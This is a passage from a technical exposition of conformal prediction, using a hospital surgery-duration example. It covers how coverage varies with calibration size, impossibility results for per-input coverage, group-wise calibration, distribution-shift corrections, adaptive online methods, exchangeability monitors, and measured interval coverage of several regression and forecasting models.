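The 90% in the proof is an average over calibration sets as well as over new cases, but the hospital has only one calibration set. If its 19 operations went unusually smoothly, the margin will be too small for every later patient until someone recalibrates.

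When scores have no ties, the true coverage that results from a random calibration set follows a known distribution:

coverage ~ Beta((1 − α)(n + 1), α(n + 1)).

A Beta distribution describes a random quantity between 0 and 1. This one has mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2). It arises because the coverage of a margin is the share of all possible new errors that are no larger than it. Expressed as shares in this way, the n calibration errors are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, whatever the original errors looked like, and the k-th smallest of n such numbers has a Beta distribution. (If (1 − α)(n + 1) is not a whole number, the exact parameters are k and n + 1 − k.) For 90% intervals:

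| Calibration cases | k | Standard deviation of coverage | Range for the middle 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 6.5 points | 77.4% to 98.1% |
| 100 | 91 | 3.0 points | 84.8% to 94.5% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 0.9 points | 88.4% to 91.5% |

With 100 calibration cases, about 45% of calibration sets produce coverage below 90%. That doesn't contradict the guarantee, which applies to average coverage across calibration sets, because higher coverage in the other 55% offsets the shortfall. Marques (2023) calculates in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* that a 90% chance of coverage within 5 percentage points of the 90% target requires 90 calibration cases. The same chance of coverage within 1 point requires 2,429 cases, and within half a point requires 9,733.

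This result requires slightly stronger assumptions than the basic guarantee does. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves it for independent draws from one source, and Marques proves it for an infinite exchangeable sequence. If a finite set of cases is only exchangeable, a bad calibration set can be much worse than the table shows.

All the new intervals share one margin, so a calibration set that makes the margin too small raises the chance of a miss in every test case. A system with coverage of exactly 90% has a 4% chance of 84 or fewer hits in 100, as shown in the previous section. For a system calibrated on 100 cases, that chance is about 10%. A failed binomial test is still good evidence that this system's coverage is below 90%, but it is weaker evidence that anyone applied the method incorrectly, since correct use produces such systems fairly often.

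A user who wants protection against an unlucky calibration set can use a larger error than the formula prescribes. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the condition for this, based on the binomial distribution. With 100 calibration cases, using the 96th smallest error instead of the 91st gives coverage of at least 90% for about 98% of calibration sets. Average coverage rises to 95%, so the intervals are usually wider than necessary. With 1,000 cases, average coverage has to rise only to between 91% and 92% for 95% of calibration sets to give at least 90% coverage.

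Split conformal prediction is unusual in offering this protection without further assumptions. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (Liang and Barber, 2025) describes the worst case that an average guarantee permits, in which coverage is near zero for about one dataset in ten and near 100% for the rest. Earlier work by Bian and Barber showed that this can happen with full conformal prediction. It can also happen with the *jackknife+*, which gets its errors by leaving out one case at a time and refitting. The jackknife+ also has a weaker assumption-free guarantee of only 1 − 2α, or 80% for a nominal 90%. The counterexamples use contrived models, but Bian and Barber also saw low coverage for some datasets with ordinary linear regression when there were about as many variables as cases.

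Liang and Barber prove that both methods are safe if the model is stable, meaning that replacing a modest number of training cases barely changes its predictions. Ridge regression is known to be stable in this sense. For most modern models nobody can prove stability, and testing on data can't establish it without further assumptions. That favours the split version when an unlucky training sample would do serious harm, even though splitting leaves less data for training.

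### How many cases a finite interval needs

If k is larger than n, there is no k-th smallest error to use. The method then has to return an infinite interval, because no finite margin would satisfy the guarantee. To avoid this, ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ must be at most n, which is the same as

n ≥ (1 − α)/α.

A 99% interval needs at least 0.99/0.01 = 99 calibration cases. With 98 cases, 0.99 × 99 = 98.01, which rounds up to k = 99, one more than the number of cases. With 99 cases, k = 0.99 × 100 = 99, so the margin is the largest error in the calibration set.

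A margin that depends on one extreme case is unreliable. With 99 calibration cases, coverage averages 99%, but it is below 99% for 37% of calibration sets. For about 5% of sets it is below 97%, which means the system's intervals miss the truth more than three times as often as stated.

Confidence that coverage reaches the nominal level takes about three times as many cases as a finite interval does:

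| Nominal level | Fewest cases for a finite interval | Fewest cases for coverage of at least the nominal level, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |

The last column assumes that the user sets the margin to the largest calibration error. Every calibration case is then a hit, so the column's 29 and 299 match the previous section's figures for a test with no misses.

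### No useful method can promise coverage for every input

A surgeon wants to know about a particular patient, not the average one. The ideal guarantee would be at least 90% coverage for each exact combination of age, weight, blood pressure and the model's other inputs. This is achievable if the inputs can take only a few values, but not if they vary continuously and no exact combination has a positive probability of occurring. Vovk proved a version of this impossibility result in 2012, building on work by Lei and Wasserman.

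The proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* starts with any exact combination of patient inputs and any absurd duration, such as 5,000 minutes. Suppose a second hospital is identical to the first, except that one case in ten million is a patient with these exact inputs and an operation of exactly 5,000 minutes. Every patient with these inputs at the second hospital has a 5,000-minute operation, because the combination otherwise has zero probability. A method that guarantees 90% coverage for every input, whatever the data, must therefore give this patient a range that includes 5,000 minutes with a probability of at least 90%.

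But the method relies on past cases, and 1,000 past cases from the second hospital have at most a one in 10,000 chance of including the planted patient. If they don't include that patient, they are indistinguishable from cases at the first hospital. So at the first hospital too, where nothing is wrong, the range for this patient must include 5,000 minutes with a probability of at least 89.99%. Making the planted patient rarer brings this figure arbitrarily close to 90%. The same is true of 50,000 minutes and every other value, so the range has infinite length at least 90% of the time.

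By the same theorem, a method with this guarantee gives infinite ranges for all data with continuous inputs, however smooth the real pattern is. It can do no better than the rule from the first section that returns every possible value nine times in ten and nothing otherwise. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for the related problem of giving an interval for the average or median outcome at each input.

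We can guarantee coverage for every patient if we assume something about the data. For example, if operation times follow a straight line plus normally distributed noise, standard formulas give the correct coverage for each patient, and the guarantee is as reliable as the assumption. Combining such a model with conformal prediction is a sensible compromise, because coverage will be close to even across patients if the model is right, and marginal coverage still holds if it is wrong. The theorem doesn't rule out even coverage in real systems. A conformalized quantile regression with a good quantile model may have nearly 90% coverage for every patient, but the calibration data alone isn't enough to prove it.

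*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* considers weaker guarantees that might still be useful. One is 90% coverage within every group that makes up at least 5% of cases, without naming the groups in advance. A crude way to achieve this is to issue 99.5% intervals for every case. Misses are then at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if they all fall in one group with 5% of the cases, that group's miss rate is at most 10%. With normally distributed errors, these intervals are 71% wider than 90% intervals, and they need at least 199 calibration cases to be finite. A further theorem shows that with such errors and continuous inputs, no method can provide this guarantee with shorter intervals on average.

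### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

The problem is much easier when the groups are named beforehand. Vovk gives the example of a system that claims a 5% error rate but errs for 10% of men and 0% of women, and notes that both could be unhappy with the claim. The solution is to calibrate men and women separately. The system sorts the errors of the men in the calibration set, takes the k-th smallest with n equal to the number of men, and uses that margin only for men. It then does the same for women. The cases within each group are still exchangeable, so the rank argument applies and coverage is at least the nominal level for both groups. This method is called *Mondrian* conformal prediction.

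In the first section's hospital example, calibrating the two groups separately would widen the intervals for patients with the rare disease until their coverage averaged at least 90%, and would narrow the intervals for routine patients.

The groups can also depend on the outcome. A hospital could ask for 90% coverage among operations that turn out to last more than four hours, the ones that disrupt its schedule. Nobody knows in advance which operations those are, so the method tests each possible duration against the past errors of the group it would belong to.

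Calibrating each group separately takes more data, because every minimum in the previous tables now applies to each group. A finite 99% interval requires at least 99 calibration cases from the group. If a disease affects 2% of patients, a hospital that calibrates on patients as they arrive needs about 4,950 of them before it can expect 99 with the disease. With fewer than 99, the method gives those patients infinite intervals. This at least shows that the data can't support a finite 99% interval for them, whereas a single margin for everyone would have given them a finite interval without guaranteeing 99% coverage for their group.

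Small groups also make coverage less predictable. If 1,000 calibration cases are split into 20 groups of 50, the standard deviation of each group's coverage at the 90% level is about 4 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a single margin based on all 1,000. Some of the 20 groups will probably have coverage well below 90%. Merging groups with similar errors reduces this variation, but coverage is then again only an average across each merged group.

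Whoever sets up the system must define the groups without looking at the calibration errors, but may use the training data. The basic method also puts each case in exactly one group, so overlapping groups, such as women and patients over 70, need a workaround. The simplest is to calibrate separately for each of the four combinations of sex and age. The number of calibration cases needed grows quickly with the number of features. Ten yes/no features have 1,024 combinations, which need at least 9,216 calibration cases for finite 90% intervals, even if the cases divide evenly. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* cites newer methods, by Jung and colleagues and by Gibbs and colleagues, that handle overlapping groups directly.

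## What distribution shift does to the guarantee

Suppose a hospital's 90% intervals contain the true operation time for 93% of easy operations and 63% of hard ones. If nine in ten operations are easy, marginal coverage is

0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 63% = 90%,

as claimed. Then the hospital starts taking referrals from the whole region, and half of its operations are hard. Coverage falls to

0.5 × 93% + 0.5 × 63% = 78%.

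The miss rate has more than doubled, from 10% to 22%, although the model hasn't changed and neither has coverage within either group.

The proof of conformal prediction's guarantee doesn't apply here because it assumes that the new operation's error is equally likely to have any rank among the calibration errors. When hard operations are more common than they were among the calibration cases, the new error tends to rank high. Statisticians call a difference between the calibration cases and the new ones a *distribution shift*.

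Calibrating easy and hard operations separately would have prevented the loss, because if coverage is at least 90% in both groups, it is at least 90% in any mix of them. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* makes the general point that if coverage holds at every input, it still holds after any change in how often the inputs occur, though no useful method can guarantee such coverage for continuous inputs.

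### What can change

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs | The outcomes to expect from a given input | The hospital's patients get older |
| Label shift | How often each outcome occurs | The inputs that go with a given outcome | Flu becomes more common, but its symptoms don't change |
| Subpopulation shift | The mix of groups | Everything within each group | More referrals of hard operations |
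| Change in the relation | The outcomes to expect from a given input | Possibly the inputs | A new surgical technique takes longer |

A shift's row in the table depends partly on what the data record. If the hospital's records show which operations are hard, the extra referrals are a covariate shift. If they don't, a patient with a given record is more likely to be a hard case than before, so the relation between the recorded inputs and the outcome has also changed. Several of the repairs below assume that this relation stays the same.

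Some shifts do not reduce coverage. A change in a feature the model does not use may leave its errors unchanged, and coverage goes up if outcomes become less noisy.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any single event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no possible outcomes. If the hospital's records show which operations are hard, the distance between its old and new cases is 0.4, because the chance of a hard operation rose from 10% to 50% and no other event's probability changed by more.

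Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, use this distance to limit the damage. For independent cases, their result implies

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 × (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/(n + 1),

where dᵢ is the distance between the distribution of calibration case i and that of the new case. The proof swaps the new case with a randomly chosen calibration case. After the swap, the rank argument works again, and the distance limits how much the swap can have changed the probability of a hit. The factor of 2 appears because a swap disturbs two positions.

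In the hospital example, this guarantees only about 10% coverage. If all the calibration cases come from one source and the new case is independent of them, a simpler argument removes the factor of 2. Once the margin is set, a hit is a single event, so its probability can't change by more than 0.4. That raises the guarantee to 50%, still far below the actual 78%.

Barber and colleagues also prove a much tighter version of the bound, which uses the distance between the distributions of the errors instead of the full cases. Suppose the hospital's margin is 31 minutes and the errors in both groups are normally distributed. The stated coverage rates then imply standard deviations of about 17 minutes for easy operations and 35 for hard ones. The distance between the old and new distributions of absolute error is only 0.13, so coverage is at least 77%.

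But the hospital would need to know the distance. It can't calculate this directly from a sample of new cases, because two samples of continuous data usually share no values and so look completely different even if they come from the same source. Cases without known outcomes also don't show whether the relation between the inputs and the outcome has changed. The distance between the error distributions is easier to estimate, since each error is a single number, but this takes new cases with known outcomes, and a hospital with enough of those could recalibrate on them instead.

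Barber and colleagues concede that the bound is meaningless when it is very large, and that users need some prior idea of how the data will change. They also point out that the loss is subtracted from coverage whatever the nominal level. A loss of two percentage points raises the miss rate of a 90% interval from 10% to 12%, but it triples that of a 99% interval, from 1% to 3%.

A rough idea of the change can be enough to choose weights. If the data drift over time, recent errors are more relevant than old ones, so Barber and colleagues give a calibration case from k steps ago the weight ρ^k, with ρ slightly below 1. The margin is a weighted quantile of the errors. If the distribution moves by at most ε per step, coverage falls by at most 2ε/(1 − ρ), which is two percentage points for ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001. After a sudden change k steps ago, the loss is at most about ρ^k, which for the same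 ρ is 37 points after 100 steps and 5 after 300.

These fixed weights do not weaken the coverage guarantee if the data turn out to be exchangeable, but they reduce the amount of data behind each interval. With ρ = 0.99, all past cases together weigh less than 99 times as much as the new case, so a 99% interval is infinite no matter how many past cases there are.

### Reweighting by how common each input has become

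If the hospital knows exactly how its inputs have changed, it can restore the full guarantee. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration case by the *likelihood ratio*

w(x) = (probability of input x among new cases) / (probability of input x among calibration cases).

The ratio is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, for easy operations and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for hard ones. Each hard operation in the calibration set therefore counts nine times as much as an easy one. If the errors are normally distributed, this weighting raises the margin from 31 minutes to about 45 and returns coverage to 90%.

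The proof changes one step of the rank argument. If we know all n + 1 cases but not which one is new, exchangeability makes each equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, each case's chance of being new is instead proportional to its weight, so the right cutoff is a weighted quantile.

Uneven weights reduce the effective number of calibration cases. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate that number with a common rule of thumb, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the hospital's 900 easy and 100 hard cases it gives 360, so the 1,000 cases are about as informative as 360 would be without a shift. The method also counts the new case's own weight and treats its error as infinite. Suppose patients over 90 make up one in 10,000 of the population that supplied the calibration cases, but one in ten new patients. Their weight is 1,000, and a calibration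 set of 1,000 cases probably contains none of them. If it contains none, a new patient over 90 holds more than half of the total weight, and the interval is infinite.

The guarantee assumes that the relation between input and outcome is the same as before, that every input that can occur now was possible during calibration, and that the likelihood ratio is known up to a constant factor. In practice people estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell new inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives probability p that a case is new, the weight is p/(1 − p). This method needs no outcomes for the new cases, but the guarantee is no longer exact when the ratio is estimated. The estimates can also be badly wrong. When Tibshirani and colleagues tried a random forest on data with only five features, it sometimes gave a probability of 1 that a case was new, which implies an infinite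 weight, so they capped the probabilities at 0.99.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows in an exercise that a hospital that knows only a range of possible ratios can use the widest interval that any of them gives. If the share of hard operations is somewhere between 10% and 50%, a margin of 45 minutes gives at least 90% coverage across that range. If the share is still 10%, this margin is wider than necessary and coverage is about 97%. Allowing every possible ratio would mean requiring coverage at every input, which again makes the intervals infinite.

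The same method handles label shift by using ratios of outcome frequencies as weights. It also handles a change in the relation between input and outcome if the user knows the ratio for every combination of the two, but hardly anyone does.

Another complication arises when an AI system chooses its own next cases. It can propose new experiments based on earlier results, for example, so that its inputs depend on its calibration data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses this *feedback covariate shift*, which the standard weights don't account for. Valid weights exist in principle for any data distribution, but computing them requires the probability of every possible ordering of the cases.

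### When nobody knows the new mix

Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, deal with new data that mix known groups in unknown proportions. They work on classification, where the counterpart of an interval is a *prediction set*, a list of labels that should include the true one. Their method trains a second model, a domain classifier, to estimate the probability λₖ that a new case belongs to group k. It then uses the smallest cutoff q for which

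λ₁ × m₁(q)/(n₁ + 1) + λ₂ × m₂(q)/(n₂ + 1) + … ≥ 1 − α,

where nₖ is the number of calibration cases in group k and mₖ(q) is how many of them have scores of at most q. If the classifier is certain of the group, this is ordinary calibration within that group.

Wang and colleagues prove that the prediction sets have the stated coverage if the domain classifier gives the true group probabilities. They then relax this condition, requiring only that the probabilities be right on average, within every possible mix, among cases that receive the same estimate. A variant that averages the classifier's output over a batch of new cases needs the average to be right only within each mix as a whole. They consider this last condition easy to satisfy, and cite a study which found that well-trained models tend to come close to the stricter condition on cases with the same estimate without special treatment.

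That seems optimistic when groups overlap, because the true probabilities depend on the mix. Suppose the only clue to a hard operation is a feature that 80% of hard cases and 20% of easy ones have. When 10% of operations are hard, a patient with the feature has a 31% chance of being a hard case. When half are hard, the chance is 80%. A classifier that learned the old probabilities would estimate that about 17% of cases in the new mix are hard instead of 50%, and the cutoff would be too low. The method is more reliable when the inputs nearly determine which group a case belongs to, since the mix then has little effect on the probabilities.

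The guarantee also breaks when a group is missing from the calibration data. Wang and colleagues have a version for data without group labels, which gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one. They support it only with experiments.

### Using the model's own answers as labels

A hospital that buys a new scanner will quickly have plenty of new images, but no confirmed diagnoses for them. One shortcut is to treat the model's own answers as if they were correct, and calibrate on these *pseudo-labels*. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, work out what this can guarantee for classifiers. They assume that each label is as common as before, and that the inputs belonging to each label have moved by no more than a fixed distance. Reweighting by input doesn't generally work in this setting,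 because the relation between input and label may have changed. Their bound is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (loss on the old data) − (sensitivity × size of the shift).

The loss ranges from 0 to 1, counting wrong answers fully and narrowly correct ones partially. The sensitivity is how fast the classifier's scores can change as the input changes. If the nominal level is 80%, the loss is 0.10 and the shift term is 0.15, the guaranteed coverage is 55%.

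The method falls short because a model's preferred label always has the best score. Errors measured against pseudo-labels are therefore too small, and so is the cutoff. With the score that Siahkali and colleagues use and a finite cutoff, each prediction set has at most one label (barring ties), so coverage can't exceed the classifier's accuracy on the new data. If accuracy has dropped to 60%, coverage is at most 60%, whatever the nominal level. For an interval around a point prediction, the simplest version of the method is useless because the prediction's distance from itself is always zero.

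Siahkali and colleagues improve on plain pseudo-labels by using a random label instead wherever the classifier is unsure. Random labels tend to have worse scores, which raises the cutoff. They set how often to do this by checking coverage on labelled data from before the shift. They prove that coverage is never lower than with plain pseudo-labels, but they don't prove that it reaches the nominal level. In their experiments, it fell short under strong shifts.

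### Labelling some of the new cases

Most of these difficulties go away when outcomes are known for even a modest number of cases from the new population. Calibration cases drawn from that population are exchangeable with later ones, so the original proof applies whatever kind of shift took place. If the calibration set is small, coverage can still be several points below the target, as it can without a shift.

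Recalibration restores only marginal coverage, however, so the misses may still fall mostly where the old model is weak. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the labelled new cases into two parts. The first part trains an *audit model*, which predicts whether the old model will classify a given case correctly. Its inputs can include the old model's stated confidence and how far the case lies from the old training data. The second part calibrates prediction sets that combine the two models, and these sets should be larger where the old model is likely to fail. Marginal coverage holds even if the audit model is poor, because calibration comes afterwards and uses separate cases. This version aims for more even coverage across easy and hard cases but does not guarantee it.

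A stricter version guarantees coverage within groups that the audit model defines, such as cases where it puts the chance of a correct answer below 70%. For the groups that a perfect audit model would define, the guarantee drops by

(1 + α) × (share of all cases put in the wrong group) / (the group's share of all cases).

If the audit model misplaces 2% of cases and the group makes up 20% of the population, the 90% guarantee falls to 79%. So small groups need a very accurate audit model, but the hospital has only half of a small sample to train it on. The hospital also has to repeat the whole procedure if the population changes again.

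### Adjusting after every miss

Some systems learn the true value soon after issuing each interval, and can correct themselves as they go. In *adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced, the system keeps a working miss rate αₜ and sets the interval for day t from the 1 − αₜ quantile of past errors. After each outcome it updates the rate:

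αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is a step size. Gibbs and Candès use γ = 0.005. At the 90% level, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss.

The long-run guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping. If αₜ falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite and can't miss, so αₜ rises again. If it goes above 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so αₜ falls. The working rate therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since every miss and every hit moves it by a fixed amount, misses and hits can't get far out of balance:

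|miss rate over T days − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

This bound holds for any data and any model, with no assumption about probability, but it tightens slowly. With a starting rate of 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the right-hand side is 181/T, so bringing the limit down to one percentage point takes 18,100 days, or about 72 years of trading days. Most of that margin allows for too few misses. The same calculation gives a tighter limit on too many misses, which is (α₁ + γ)/γ = 21 above the expected number, counting from the first day. In the first 250 days there can be at most 46 misses, compared with the expected 25.

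The long-run guarantee does not limit the risk of a miss on a particular day. Suppose a hospital forecasts daily admissions, and every tenth day it takes emergencies for the whole region. The intervals are right on the nine ordinary days and miss on the tenth. αₜ returns to its starting value after each cycle, so the rule never makes a lasting correction. The long-run miss rate is 10%, as intended, but every miss falls on a day when the hospital is under pressure. The trivial predictor that alternates between infinite and empty ranges also passes this long-run test.

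The rule can also adapt slowly after a sudden change. Starting from αₜ = 0.1, it may take 23 misses in a row before the interval becomes infinite. After a long and very predictable period, αₜ may be much higher, and it could take more than 200.

A larger γ shortens such runs but makes the widths less stable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes a similar rule that adjusts the margin itself, and shows that with a fixed step size, the chance of a hit on the next day never stops swinging between values near 0 and values near 1, even when the data are independent draws from one source. Steps that shrink over time let the chance settle at 1 − α if the distribution of scores also settles, but once the steps are tiny, the system responds slowly to a shift.

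Stronger guarantees about short periods need stronger assumptions. Gibbs and Candès's earlier short-term result required a known amount of shift, data from a type of random process called a hidden Markov model, and a fixed prediction model. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) says that none of the three can reasonably be expected in practice, and replaces the method with one that needs none of them. Its bound limits how far the working rate strays, on average over a period, from the rate that would give correct coverage. The bound still assumes that the error distributions are fairly smooth, and it doesn't guarantee correct coverage on any particular day.

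All these rules depend on a steady supply of outcomes. A model that forecasts five-year survival would wait five years for its first correction.

### An alarm for broken exchangeability

A system can leave the intervals uncorrected and watch for evidence that the guarantee no longer applies. Each new case gets a *conformal p-value*, the share of all cases so far, including the new one, whose errors are at least as large as its own, so an unusually large error gives a small p-value. If the cases are exchangeable and no errors are tied, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

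The monitor starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it after each case by a factor such as

(1 − λp)/(1 − λ/2),

with λ fixed between 0 and 1. For λ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the total by 1.3, a p-value of 0.5 leaves it alone, and a p-value of 1 cuts it by a third. This works like a bet against exchangeability at fair odds or slightly worse. As long as the data are exchangeable, the expected next total is never above the current one. A sequence of totals with this property is a *supermartingale*, and monitors of this kind go by the name of conformal test martingales.

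By a theorem called Ville's inequality, such a total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 if it starts at 1 and never goes negative. An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system, even if someone checks the total after every case, which an ordinary binomial test doesn't allow.

Being able to keep checking the results makes detection somewhat slower. In the hospital example with normal errors, suppose the monitor starts betting after 1,000 calibration cases, just as the share of hard operations jumps from 10% to 50%. With λ = 0.5, the total would typically need around 150 new operations to reach 100. A binomial test at the 1% level would have an 80% chance of detecting the fall to 78% coverage with about 76 operations, if the tester happened to start when the shift occurred.

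The simple bet does much worse if the shift comes late. The total tends to shrink during a stable period, and 1,000 ordinary operations would typically reduce it to a few billionths. It would then have to grow back before it could trigger an alarm. Restarting from 1 periodically avoids this, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* offers this bet only as an illustration and points to more powerful ones.

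Each new case has to join the pool that later cases are compared with, because p-values that all use the same fixed calibration set are not independent. The choice of score determines which changes the monitor can detect. With errors as scores, this bet detects when errors grow but not when they shrink. That suits someone worried about undercoverage, but it requires the outcomes. A score based on inputs alone works without outcomes, but can't detect a new surgical technique that makes the same operations take longer.

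## Measured coverage of regression models on familiar data

Many prediction models produce intervals without a conformal step. No coverage theorem applies to these models, so the only way to learn how often their intervals contain the truth is to count. The easiest test uses new cases of the same kind as the training data.

A prediction can miss for three reasons. Outcomes are partly random, so two identical patients can have operations of different lengths. The model learned from a limited sample, and other patients would have produced a different model. Its form may also be wrong, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. Each of the common ways of producing an interval leaves out at least one of these sources of error.

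### How a model comes to output an interval

The simplest design predicts a mean and a variance, and takes the interval from a normal distribution. A prediction of 120 minutes with a standard deviation of 20 gives a 90% interval of 87 to 153 minutes. This interval accounts for randomness in the outcome if the errors are normal, but it treats the fitted mean and variance as exact, which is risky with little data. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* that the variance predicted by such a network collapsed during training.

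Quantile regression predicts the two ends of an interval directly, so it needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. However, these ends are estimates, and the interval does not allow for error in them. In *Targeted tuning of random forests for quantile estimation and prediction intervals* (2025), 80% intervals from quantile forests (sets of decision trees that estimate percentiles) averaged 80.3% coverage with default settings. Coverage ranged from 69.8% to 90.4% depending on the test setting.

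An *ensemble* is a set of models that differ, for example, in their random starting points. Their disagreement indicates how much a prediction depends on the particular fit. Suppose two networks predict that an operation will take 110 and 130 minutes. The standard deviation between them is 10 minutes, but an interval based only on that would leave out the randomness in how long surgery takes. If each network also predicts a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the combined variance is 20² + 10² = 500, for a standard deviation of about 22 minutes. Networks trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, which their disagreement doesn't reveal.

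A *Bayesian* model starts from a prior distribution over its parameters and updates it with the data to get a posterior. Repeatedly drawing parameters from the posterior, and then an outcome from the resulting model, gives intervals that account for uncertainty from both limited data and random outcomes. These intervals can still be wrong if the prior or the form of the model is wrong, and the exact posterior takes too much computation to find for large neural networks.

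*Monte Carlo dropout* is an approximate method that needs little computation. It switches off random parts of a network, repeats the prediction many times and measures the spread. That spread reflects uncertainty about the model, so an interval based on it alone omits the noise in the outcome. *Quantile-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the coverage of dropout intervals on 19 datasets ranged from 31% to 100%, with a median of 50%. These results vary too much to match any single nominal level.

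Coverage depends on the training sample as well as the method. Zhan and colleagues drew 50 training sets of 50 cases each from one synthetic pool and tested every resulting model on the same 360 cases. The standard deviation of coverage for nominal 90% intervals was 4.7 percentage points with dropout and 16.9 points with SWAG, which fits a normal distribution to the network's weights late in training. With so few training cases, good coverage from one model is weak evidence about the coverage of another model trained with the same method.

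### Recalibrating a predicted distribution

In 2018, Volodymyr Kuleshov, Nathan Fenner and Stefano Ermon proposed a correction for any regression model that predicts a full distribution. The user takes held-out cases with known outcomes and finds the percentile of each predicted distribution at which the true outcome fell. If the distributions are right on average, 5% of outcomes fall below the predicted 5th percentile, 50% below the median, and so on.

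Suppose the hospital's model gives these results on a large held-out set:

| Predicted percentile | Share of outcomes below it |
|---|---|
| 1st | 5% |
| 5th | 12% |
| 50th | 50% |
| 95th | 88% |
| 99th | 95% |

The model's 90% intervals run from its 5th percentile to its 95th but contain only 76% of outcomes. In fact, 5% of outcomes fall below the model's 1st percentile and 95% fall below its 99th, so the corrected interval runs between those two. For the operation with a predicted mean of 120 minutes and a standard deviation of 20, the interval becomes 73 to 167 minutes instead of 87 to 153. In practice, the method fits a rising curve through all the held-out results, so it can correct any percentile.

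Recalibration has a broader aim than a conformal guarantee. A recalibrated distribution should give usable intervals at every level, as well as probabilities for specific outcomes, such as an operation lasting more than four hours. But the recalibration curve is estimated from held-out cases, and it is reliable only when there are enough of them. Twenty cases provide very little information about the outermost 1% of outcomes. The conformal guarantee holds even with so few cases, although the interval may have to be infinite.

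Recalibration also corrects only average coverage. A model that predicted the same distribution for every operation, matching the overall spread of past durations, would need no recalibration, even though its intervals would not reflect how operations differ.

### Forecasts that look further ahead

*TinyCast* (Steinhauser, 2026) presents a forecaster with 146,505 parameters, small enough to run on a microcontroller. It predicts nine percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th, for series it has not trained on. On GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 combinations of dataset, sampling frequency and forecast length, its nominal 80% intervals contained 68.0% of outcomes.

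The shortfall grew with the forecast length:

| Forecast length | Configurations | Coverage of 80% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 55 | 83.0% |
| Medium | 21 | 67.4% |
| Long | 21 | 60.0% |

The overall figure counts every forecast point equally, so long forecasts affect it more than short ones. Weighting the three rows by their number of configurations instead would give about 75%.

Steinhauser attributes the pattern to how TinyCast extends a forecast. It predicts 48 steps, adds its own median forecast to the history as if those values had been observed, and then predicts the next 48. This discards the uncertainty in the first block, so later intervals do not widen enough. The three forecast lengths do not all use the same datasets, which could have produced the pattern by itself. But among the 14 datasets that appear at all three lengths, the gap between short and long forecasts was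 larger, at 25.9 points instead of 23.0.

Feeding back a randomly sampled percentile instead of the median raised coverage on long forecasts to only 66.3%. Steinhauser did not separate the possible causes of the remaining shortfall. Recalibration couldn't easily fix the shortfall, because an interval that covered 80% of outcomes would need percentiles beyond the 10th and 90th, and TinyCast doesn't predict any that far out.

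A model can feed its median forecasts back in as inputs and still have good coverage many years ahead. In *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network on the fertility histories of 230 countries and territories. The network forecasts one year at a time and feeds each median into the next step, but it also receives the number of the forecast year as an input, which probably helps it learn how much to widen its intervals. In populations that started with fewer than 1.5 births per woman, its 80% intervals contained 80.0% of observations in forecast years 11 to 15.

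Ciganda and colleagues tested 15-year forecasts from 1995, 2000 and 2006 on 144 populations, training each model only on earlier data. Average coverage was close to the nominal 80% and 95%, but coverage varied widely between populations. The 95% intervals contained every observation in 57% of populations and fewer than 80% of observations in 6% of them.

Some of this variation would occur even with accurate intervals. Each population has up to 45 observations, 15 from each starting year. If each observation fell inside or outside its interval independently of the others, accurate 95% intervals would contain all 45 in about 10% of populations, and fewer than 80% in almost none. But fertility changes slowly, so a forecast that misses in one year will often miss in the next. If each 15-year forecast contained either all of its observations or none, the intervals would contain all 45 in 86% of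 populations and fewer than 80% in the other 14%. The measured 57% and 6% lie between these extremes, so they don't prove that the intervals are systematically worse for some populations.

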